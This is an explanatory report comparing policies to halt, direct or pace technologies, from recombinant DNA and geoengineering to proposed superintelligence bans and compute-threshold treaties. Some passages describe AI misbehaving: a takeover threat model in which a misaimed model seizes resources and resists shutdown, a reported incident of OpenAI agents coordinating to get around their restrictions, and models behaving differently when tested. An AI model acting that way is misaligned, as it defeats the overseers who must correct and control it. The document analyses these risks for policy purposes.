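Spray-can makers found substitutes for CFCs, but sometimes nobody knows how to make a technology safe. A rule that demands safety then amounts to a ban, and a looser rule allows the harm. Regulators who set a technology-forcing standard are betting that somebody will invent a safe version in time. That bet makes sense when everyone can see that a product has failed and it stays off the market, but much less sense when developers can't tell whether they have met the standard until people are using the product.

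Some catastrophes also allow no recovery. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of a technology carries a 2% risk of one. The chance of getting through thirty generations is then 0.98^30, or about 55%. Thierer's trial and error does not help against such a risk. But if a better design cut the risk to 0.1% per generation, the chance would rise to 97%. The case for halting a technology therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

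Competition between countries is a reason to halt a technology rather than direct it only if an agreement to halt is easier to check. If the harmful version of a technology gives its users an advantage, a country that insists on the safe version falls behind one that does not, and a country that bans both versions falls further behind. Both policies therefore need rivals' agreement. A halt is sometimes easier to verify, since an inspector can see whether a large data centre exists but would need deep access to a rival's software to judge whether it follows a safe design. Halting is no longer easier to check when the equipment is small and cheap, or when permitted and forbidden uses look alike from outside.

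### Technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, made the historical argument for restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. Maas counts a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely as restraint, even if the decision covers only deployment. The essay lists candidate cases from the published record, including long delays and deliberate abandonments. It was a work in progress and gives no rule for what belongs on the list.

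Many of the delays do not fit the definition. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. These cases show that a useful technology can arrive very late, but not that a society can decide to do without one.

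The abandoned weapons are better evidence. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon designed to spread radioactive material. Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only ten have acquired it, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, according to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

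One objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they cost too much or did not work. Teller's bomb was far bigger than any target required. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, apparently more out of disappointment than caution. Maas grants that officials sometimes thought a technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that political infighting ended others. Concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases.

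Maas replies that unbuilt technologies leave little record, and that later readers too easily assume they could never have worked. This is plausible, but it cannot establish the motive in any particular case. Maas's list, like the lists of simultaneous inventions, also cannot show how often such cases occur, but it does make it harder to claim that states always race to build whatever looks strategically promising.

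AI Impacts, a research group, tried to address the objection by estimating what people had given up. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but avoided or pursued slowly: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Korzekwa (2023) summarised the results in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and warned that the summary sounds more confident than its author is.

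Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion a year. Nobody has deployed it, and for a long time climate scientists and activists discouraged even research into it. This taboo held back the whole field until Paul Crutzen, a prestigious atmospheric scientist, weakened it by publishing a paper on the idea in 2006. The number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold in about two years.

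In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for a covid vaccine came after regulators had approved several by the usual route. Medical ethics boards enforced this caution, although researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

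These cases suggest that social norms backed by enforceable rules can hold even when breaking them would bring very large benefits. But those benefits would have gone mostly to the public, which Korzekwa considers the biggest reason for doubt. It isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing a month or two sooner. An AI company can charge for what its models do, so it has a more direct incentive to break such norms. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took years to build with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Those conditions are weaker or absent in AI, which has profitable products at every stage.

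### The argument about superintelligence

The strongest modern demand for restraint concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argued that nobody should build it with anything like current methods. If anyone does, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*).

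Advocates of a halt argue from how AI models are made. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, but nobody writes the model's aims into it line by line, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training. A model with the wrong aims might act on them only once it had the power to do so. If it were far more capable than people, it could take the resources they live on, and they could not switch it off. Developers would therefore have to get the aims right in the first system able to overpower them, having practised only on weaker ones.

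If every step of the argument is right, no safe version is available and the first serious failure cannot be recovered from. Many AI researchers doubt at least one step, and particularly doubt that the conclusion is nearly certain. They can point out that developers have often corrected bad behaviour in weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that weaker models are the wrong kind of system to practise on.

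Recent incidents do not settle whether to halt a technology either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that reached the internet on their own and coordinated to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode is good evidence that today's controls fail, but people found the failure and recovered from it.

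### What the proposals would stop

Proposals to halt superintelligence differ widely in what they would forbid. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) drew the broadest coalition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on 22 October, and it quickly gathered almost 65,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

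In September 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain followed with bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarized the American bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty between the United States and China, which MIRI's governance team published in November 2025 and explained in *Summary* (2026).

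| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI tools short of that level | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, plus strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanently, AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Temporarily, all advanced AI development | Advanced AI that passes a new federal agency's reviews | The pause ends once the agency has rules and reviews in place. The ban has no end date |
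| ControlAI (draft) | AI able to neutralise the British government, armed forces, police or intelligence services. Also the automation of AI research | Other AI, if developers take set precautions against dangerous skills | No end date |
| MIRI | Training above 10^24 operations, further training of existing models above 10^23, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Training below 10^22, inspected runs between the limits, and narrow uses such as medical diagnosis | Amendment by US–Chinese consensus. A country may leave after 12 months' notice |

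The 2025 statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or who would judge whether scientists agree. A person could sign it and still want companies to keep improving today's models. That probably helped the coalition grow, but it leaves open where development should stop.

A court might read the American bill as outlawing products that already have many millions of users. Companies were selling models in late 2026 that match people on many kinds of mental work, and the ban extends to any system that someone could "easily" modify to do so. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

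ControlAI's draft bill defines the system it forbids by the damage that system could do, and tries to stop development before it reaches that point. It singles out four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The law would presume that a developer whose work materially improved one of these skills had run a substantial risk of building superintelligence, and the maximum sentence is life. Since a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, the presumption could cover much ordinary progress. Although the bill is meant to halt one form of AI, it also includes measures to direct AI, such as telling ministers to make developers filter their training data and avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour.

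MIRI relies on compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which legal duties apply. A limit of 10^24 operations is strict, since about 30 models had passed ten times that amount by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Governments would also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored buildings. According to the notes in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related treaty on the book's website, 16 H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster would need two years at full speed to reach the training limit of 10^24.

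Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually stop working. MIRI would therefore let officials adjust the threshold and would restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. Restricting research would intrude much more than capping big training runs, because it would forbid some people to look for certain ideas.

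None of these proposals was close to adoption in September 2026. The American bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but the government said a ban was not the right approach. It was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near miss.

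### How a halt on gene splicing became a set of rules

In one well-known case, researchers stopped their work, developed a safer method and started again. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. They feared that the bacterium might spread cancer if it escaped.

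In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those linked to cancer. Other recombinant work could continue. Vermeer reports that Berg later recalled all university and industry laboratories observing the moratorium, although some scientists thought it overcautious.

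About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the research should resume. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also attended. They agreed that most of the research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the riskiest permitted work needed sealed rooms and filtered air. They also agreed that a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, should still not be done.

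The participants also called for biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could not easily move to other bacteria. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) built both ideas into guidelines in 1976. Researchers who used a weaker host could often work in a less elaborate laboratory, which gave them a reason to choose safer organisms. For one class of host, the guidelines allowed no more than about one in 100 million of the altered bacteria to survive in natural conditions. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a strain to meet this standard. It needed nutrients that the gut does not supply, and bile killed it.

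The moratorium had therefore turned into something close to a technology-forcing standard, and several conditions made this possible. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Public money paid for much of it, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, without waiting for a new law. Biologists already knew how to breed bacteria that depended on laboratory food, and they could count how many survived without it. The pause was also short, and it delayed only some of each laboratory's projects by a few months.

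AI shares the first of these conditions. A few companies train the most capable models, and MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most of their chips, which TSMC makes using ASML's machines. But private investors fund the work, so no agency can stop it by refusing a grant. A safe design is also harder to find. Curtiss's bacteria were awkward to grow but could still copy DNA, which was what researchers needed, whereas a model too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to do what customers pay for. Testing is harder too, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

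A later episode in genetics shows what happens when the conditions weaken. CRISPR, a more precise editing tool that came into use around 2013, is cheap and widely available. Scientists soon asked for a moratorium on using it to make changes that children would inherit. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of edited babies anyway. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it. A court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. When scientists again proposed a global moratorium in 2019, leading colleagues objected. By then the dispute was about ethics as well as safety, which made agreement harder.

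The epidemics that people feared from recombinant DNA research in 1974 never came, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Supporters of restraint can call the moratorium a small sacrifice for protection against a possible disaster, while critics can say it guarded against a danger that didn't exist. Both descriptions fit what happened, but only because the halt was brief and there was a workable way to end it.

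### Stopping and starting again

The most common objection to halting AI, as Cappelletti notes, is that China would carry on. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do something similar now. Arms control is a fair precedent for an agreement between enemies, but a halt on superintelligence would have to be stricter. A few countries built nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and the world survived. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not allow for such exceptions. Korzekwa likewise argues that controls as good as those on nuclear power would be inadequate if a single AI system could endanger everyone.

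Critics also worry that the world would be in a worse position when development resumed than when it stopped. If a ban halted large training runs for ten years while the computing power that a given sum can buy doubled every two years, developers could then train with 32 times as much computation for the same money. They might skip the intermediate models that people would otherwise have learned from. Developers who violated the ban might also be ahead of the most careful ones, who would have stopped.

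MIRI's restrictions on chips and algorithms would partly address this by slowing the build-up. A government strong enough to maintain a halt could also insist that development resume in small steps, as pacing would. Both answers assume that the halt ends in an orderly way. If the agreement collapsed because one country had broken it, each side would have reason to hurry, and nobody would control the speed. The draft treaty is meant to guard against this by letting officials ensure that a departing country can't pursue superintelligence, but the country most determined to leave would be the least likely to cooperate.

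A halt could also prevent the research needed to end it. Opponents of geoengineering, for example, objected that nobody had shown it to be safe while they blocked experiments that might have shown it. MIRI would allow approved training runs for safety research, which helps if small models can teach researchers enough about large ones. Even then, officials might never lift the ban. Korzekwa observes that regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. They would therefore have little reason to be the first to approve a technology as frightening as superintelligence.

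Maas points out that a permanent ban could leave people more exposed to other catastrophes, which safe advanced AI might help them survive. Someone who thinks superintelligence would very likely kill everyone would accept that added risk, but someone who puts the chance at 1% might not.

MIRI's treaty would authorise cyberattacks or military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could itself start the kind of catastrophe the treaty exists to prevent. MIRI replies that governments frightened enough of superintelligence might attack even without a treaty, and that inspections and a dispute procedure would give them something to try first.

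## The case for directing innovation

The case for directing innovation is that markets can put research money into the worse version of a technology, and that a government can correct this while development continues. Unlike the case for a halt, it assumes that an acceptable version exists or that somebody could invent one. Economists have worked out the argument most fully for energy, and philosophers and security researchers have developed a related idea for technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

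### Why markets can favour the worse version

Plant breeders mostly develop crops that resist the pests of the United States and other rich countries. Poorer countries have related but different pests, so these crops do badly there and farmers mostly don't adopt them. The economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimate that research better suited to poorer countries could raise the world's farm output by about 58%.

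*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) gives five reasons why private research can serve society badly. Firms may ignore harm to outsiders, such as damage from carbon emissions. They may prefer products that sell far above cost, even when other products would do more good. Researchers may pursue whatever their colleagues find exciting. Inventors have no reason to consider whether a technology widens inequality. Finally, firms may all pursue one approach when another would have been more profitable if enough of them had tried it together.

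Acemoglu focuses on harm to outsiders and on markups (the gap between price and cost) because economists can estimate both. A government can correct them without guessing which invention will succeed. He assumes that firms are better than officials at experimenting, so he asks less of government than Mazzucato does.

### A worked example

Suppose firms can work on either of two versions of a technology, D and C. The numbers here are invented. A year's research on D earns the firm 10 but causes 6 in harm to other people, so society gains only 4. A year's research on C earns the firm 8 and causes no harm. Firms pick D, although society would gain twice as much from C.

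A tax above 2 on D makes C the better choice for firms. A tax of 1 would raise money and change nothing.

Suppose also that each year of work on a version adds 1 to its return. After three years C returns 11, more than D's 10, so the government can end the tax and firms will stay with C. No firm had a reason to switch alone, however patient it was, because D would have improved just as fast and stayed 2 ahead.

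If the government waits five years before acting, D returns 15 and C still returns 8. The tax must then exceed the difference of 7, and C needs eight years to overtake D.

Delay can also weaken the reason for switching. If D's harm were still 6 after the five years, society would gain 9 from D and only 8 from C, so staying with D might be better. If the harm had grown in proportion to D's return, it would be 9, and society would gain only 6 from D. So whether switching late is worthwhile depends on whether the harm grows as the technology improves.

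The example also shows why Hayek's argument about knowledge counts less against a tax than against a subsidy for a chosen version. Suppose there is a third version, E, that returns 9 and does no harm, but no official has heard of it. A tax slightly above 2 on D would lead firms to choose E, whereas a subsidy of 3 for C would lead them to choose C even though E is better.

### Clean and dirty research

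*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models a whole economy using similar reasoning. The model belongs to the theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size and policy determine where research effort goes.

In the model, firms make a single final good from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind and coal power. Workers produce each input with machines designed for it. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean machines or dirty ones. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profits from it for one period. Producing the dirty input damages the environment, which partly repairs itself, but the damage is permanent beyond a certain point, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an environmental disaster.

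Scientists go where they expect more profit, so the direction of research depends on this ratio:

Π_c / Π_d = (η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

The letters c and d stand for clean and dirty. If the ratio is above 1, clean research pays better.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Expected profit from research in a sector | Scientists choose the sector where it is higher |
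| η | Chance that a research project succeeds | Favours the sector where success is easier |
| p | Price of the input (price effect) | Favours the sector whose product is dearer, usually the backward one |
| α | Weight of machines in production, set at one third in the paper's numerical example | Determines how strongly prices affect profits |
| L | Number of workers in the sector (market-size effect) | Favours the sector with more users for a new machine |
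| A | Average quality of the sector's machines in the previous period (productivity effect) | Favours the advanced sector, because each improvement builds on earlier ones |

Suppose that clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and that research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors. The productivity term is then one half. Because clean machines are worse, the clean input costs about 59% more, which makes the price term 2. These two terms cancel, so market size decides the matter. If buyers switch fairly easily between the inputs, the clean sector has only about 40 workers for every 100 in the dirty sector, and clean research earns about 40% as much. (This leaves out the small effect of improvements made during the same period.)

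All the scientists therefore work on dirty machines. The gap in quality between dirty and clean machines grows, which makes clean research even less attractive in the next period. Without intervention, production of the dirty input grows until it causes a disaster. Lock-in here results from the choices of researchers, rather than those of buyers as in Arthur's model.

A government can break the pattern by subsidising the profits from clean research. In this example the subsidy would need to be about one and a half times those profits. It would shrink as clean machines improved, and once they were far enough ahead, scientists would work on them without a subsidy.

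Some evidence suggests that prices steer research. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of air conditioners by Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins, which found that innovation made the machines cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more efficient after the oil price rises of the 1970s.

The main exception in the model occurs when the dirty input depends on an exhaustible resource. As the resource runs out, its price rises until research moves to the clean sector without any policy, possibly in time to prevent a disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt this will happen soon with coal, which is plentiful.

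### When a temporary policy is enough

How long the policy must last depends mainly on how easily buyers can replace the dirty input with the clean one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written ε. If ε is 3, when the relative price of the dirty input rises by 1%, buyers cut their use of it by about 3% relative to the clean one.

Acemoglu and colleagues call the clean and dirty inputs strong substitutes when ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 if α is one third. In that case, as clean machines improve, buyers switch from the dirty input to the clean one fast enough that production of the dirty input stops growing. A temporary subsidy then prevents an environmental disaster if the environment was in good enough condition when the policy began.

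If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still moves all research to the clean sector for good, but production of the dirty input keeps growing. Better clean machines make the economy richer, which raises demand for the dirty input too. With ε at 1.2 and clean machines improving by 2% a year, dirty production would grow by about 0.4% a year. Even this slow growth eventually causes a disaster unless the government keeps a policy in place permanently.

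If ε, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs, is below 1, the inputs are complements, so making more of the final good requires more of both. Scientists then work on whichever sector lags, and they return to dirty machines soon after clean ones catch up. A temporary subsidy therefore has no lasting effect, and only an end to economic growth prevents an environmental disaster.

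The same model can therefore support very different policies. People who disagree about whether to direct or restrain a technology may really disagree about whether a good substitute is possible. For energy, Acemoglu and colleagues expect ε to be high, because a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm is as useful as one from a coal plant if people can store and transmit it. They assumed values of 3 and 10 in their calculations rather than estimating ε.

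They also considered research that only makes existing machines cleaner, such as work on chimney filters, which reduce the harm from a coal plant but cannot replace it. Subsidies for such research have to be permanent, and they slow growth by drawing scientists away from other improvements.

### Taxes, subsidies and delay

The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. The tax makes firms pay for the pollution they cause now. The subsidy makes up for scientists ignoring how much their work will help later scientists. A tax alone can redirect research, but it has to be much higher. In one of the paper's calculations, the initial tax had to be 40 times as high without the subsidy.

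Waiting usually does more harm than using the tax alone. If the inputs are very close substitutes and people value the distant future almost as much as the present, a ten-year delay does as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by 8.5% in every period. Delay is more harmful when the substitutes are closer, because the extra work on dirty machines is of little use once production has switched. On these numbers, a government that can pass only one of the two measures would do better to pass it than to wait for both.

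A temporary policy can also last a long time. With ε at 10, clean inputs make up 90% of production after 30 years. With ε at 3 and a higher discount rate (which gives future benefits less weight), the best policy delays the switch to clean research for about 50 years and raises the carbon tax for more than 185 years.

The model leaves out much that could make redirecting research harder. It has one country, so no firm can move abroad and no government can wait for others to pay. Its policymakers know which input is dirty and are free from lobbying. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, ask why dependence on fossil fuels has lasted so long if policy can redirect innovation. A subsidy for scientists does little to change the power stations, regulations and workers' skills that, according to work they cite, have grown up around those fuels.

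Taxes have limits outside the model too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms may treat a tax as the price of carrying on, or focus on avoiding it. This is a serious weakness when money cannot undo the harm, as with a leak of dangerous bacteria from a laboratory.

Firms have a reason to reduce harm that falls on their own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses that use an AI system bear some of the cost when it fails, so its developer can charge more for a safer one. In this market, audits and fines raise spending on safety further but reduce profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. Developers have a much weaker market incentive to prevent harm to people who buy nothing from them or their customers.

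### How large the distortions might be

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu tried to measure how far research in three fields departs from what would serve society best.

| Field | What the market favours | Best ratio of the favoured research to the alternative, as a share of the actual ratio | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Automation over tools that make workers more productive | 82% | About 1% of consumption |
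| Health care | Cures over prevention | 43–45% | 5–6% of spending on health care |
| Cars | Fossil-fuel technology over cleaner technology | 44–57% | 2–3% of consumption |

The health estimate comes from markups, which are much higher for companies that sell cures than for those that sell prevention. For example, in 2011 Bristol-Myers Squibb launched a melanoma drug that cost $120,000 per course and extended life by about four months. The estimate for cars counts only climate damage within the United States. If Acemoglu includes damage to the rest of the world, the best amount of fossil-fuel research falls almost to zero.

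That change shows how much the results depend on which harms an economist counts, and Acemoglu presents the results as rough. The manufacturing figure depends on how much workers are assumed to lose when they lose a job, and a more cautious assumption cuts it by at least half. Still, even the small distortions are worth correcting if the correction is cheap.

Acemoglu accepts that governments might do worse than markets, and cites evidence that recent Chinese industrial policy has not made the firms it supports more productive. Support for broad sectors worked better in South Korea and Finland, and US military research contracts produced more successful innovations when they did not specify the topic. This evidence favours setting a broad direction over choosing projects. Acemoglu leaves open whether lobbyists would take over even a broad policy.

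### The Porter hypothesis

In the worked example, firms lose money when a tax moves them from D to C. But Michael Porter, a professor of business strategy at Harvard, and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to innovations that recover part of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than all of it, which leaves the firms better off.

Economists distinguish two forms of the Porter hypothesis. In the weak form, regulation leads firms to innovate. In the strong form, the innovations save so much that firms become more competitive than they would have been without the regulation.

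The weak form has considerable support. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their costs of complying with environmental rules rose, but found little sign that patents increased overall. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that regulation can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. Studies of the patents that followed particular rules test the weak form more directly.

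One objection to the strong form of Porter's hypothesis is that profit-seeking firms should have found any cheaper method without a regulator's help. Porter's defenders answer that managers have limited attention and overlook savings they aren't looking for. They add that a firm may avoid paying for research its rivals could copy, whereas a rule makes the rivals spend money too. These answers plausibly explain why regulation might sometimes pay for itself, but not why it usually would.

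The evidence is also against the strong form as a general rule. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven industrial countries and in 2011 reported strong support for the weak form and none for the strong one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which contradicts both industry warnings of ruin and promises of profit. Some individual cases fit the strong form, such as the replacements for CFC propellants that turned out to be cheaper. Abiri goes too far in claiming that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", since both carmakers also needed cheaper batteries, willing investors and buyers who wanted their cars.

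The case for directing innovation needs only the weak form. A move from D to C costs firms 2 and spares other people 6 of harm, so it is worthwhile even though firms never recover that cost. Governments that promise firms will recover it make their policy easier to attack when firms have to pay.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The economic models concern harms that build up gradually. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered sudden catastrophes and supported a similar policy for a different reason. He thought that no ban on a profitable technology could be fully enforced, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

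Even if every technology arrives eventually, governments could influence which ones come first. Bostrom called this differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, sensors and protective equipment while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible, because people are safer if vaccines arrive before the weapons they protect against.

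Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, extended the idea to whole portfolios of research. They say this requires being able to predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. They first proposed the approach as a principle for responsible innovation, but their revised version describes it more modestly as one way to generate policy options, which officials should then judge on wider grounds.

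One of the paper's authors developed it in a separate chapter. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes three kinds of helpful technology:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that required a code.
- Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the source of the danger. Encryption that resists quantum computers protects secrets without making the computers any weaker.
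- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

The model of clean and dirty research suggests that substitutes and safeguards need different kinds of support. A substitute can win the market, and its sales can then fund further improvements. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments have doubled, and each fall has attracted more buyers. A lock on a warhead or a filter on a chimney makes a technology safer without replacing it, so somebody has to keep paying for it, and users may resent it. Sandberg reports that the US military was slow to adopt the locks and may have set the codes to a string of zeros.

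Many defences also protect people who never paid for them, so private firms will provide too few. Nielsen (2024) therefore treats differential development as an institutional problem of arranging markets and governments to reward technologies that improve safety rather than dangerous ones.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration in 2023. He wanted faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves, such as air filters against infection and software that is harder to hack. He also preferred defences that work without a powerful central authority, which could itself become a danger. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the proposal as a variation on Bostrom's idea that puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing attack.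 Entrepreneur First, a British company that helps people found start-ups, runs a programme under the same name.

Speeding up defence is politically easier than slowing anything down, because researchers welcome new grants but fight cuts to their field. Sandberg explains that it also requires less agreement, since a defence may need only one willing funder, while a ban fails if one laboratory ignores it. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If 20 funders independently consider a useful defence, and each has only a 15% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 96%.

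The calculation overstates the value of defence in one respect, because inventing a defence does not put it into use. A vaccine protects few people until factories produce it and the public accepts it, while an attacker may need only one working weapon. If attack takes far fewer resources than defence, speeding up defence may never be enough, and slowing the attacker's technology matters more. Bostrom's version includes both measures for this reason.

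### Technologies that serve attack and defence

The main objection to differential development is that many technologies have both beneficial and harmful uses. Early in the twentieth century, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Their process led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly increased harvests, and to the mass production of explosives that killed millions of people. A government could hardly have promoted the process for fertiliser without also advancing its use for explosives.

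Even specialists can misjudge which side a technology will help. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

A purely defensive device can also encourage attack. A country with a reliable missile shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first. *Beyond Defensive Technology* adds that a disruptive invention can favour either the established power or its challenger, and can make attacks either more or less profitable. A device's effect on the balance between the two powers therefore depends on more than whether it destroys or protects.

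Bostrom anticipated part of this objection, and counted an advance as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. That leaves differential development with fewer technologies to promote, but a government that cannot separate fertiliser from explosives can still fund work that is closer to one use than the other. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a technology acts directly on a specific danger and people can agree on whether it has worked. Software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens meets both conditions fairly well. It is hard to turn into a weapon, and researchers can test how many dangerous orders it catches.

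Sandberg expects the approach to work least well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. Bostrom himself, for example, listed superintelligence in 2002 among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it might help people control nanotechnology and other dangers. Many people who now worry about catastrophic risk would rank it first among the technologies to delay.

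An advance that helps both attackers and defenders can still favour defenders if they get it first. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. If engineers get the program several months before criminals do, they can repair many of the flaws first. That lead requires either faster work on repairs or a delay before everyone else gets the program.

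## The case for limiting the pace of AI development

Delaying a technology can be valuable even if people eventually build the same thing. When a technology spreads over ten years instead of two, its first harms appear while it is not yet widely used, and engineers and lawmakers have longer to respond. Pacing is a third kind of policy, distinct from restraint, which forbids a version of a technology, and directing, which favours one. In practice, it can turn into either of the others. It becomes a halt if the limit is never raised, and it redirects development if the limit covers only one measure of progress, because developers then shift towards work that the measure misses.

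### Learning by waiting and by scaling up

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman worked out the basic economics in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes every industry that adopts it more productive but may prove dangerous, which people learn only over time. If it does, some industries that adopted it cannot go back. The best course is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt it too soon.

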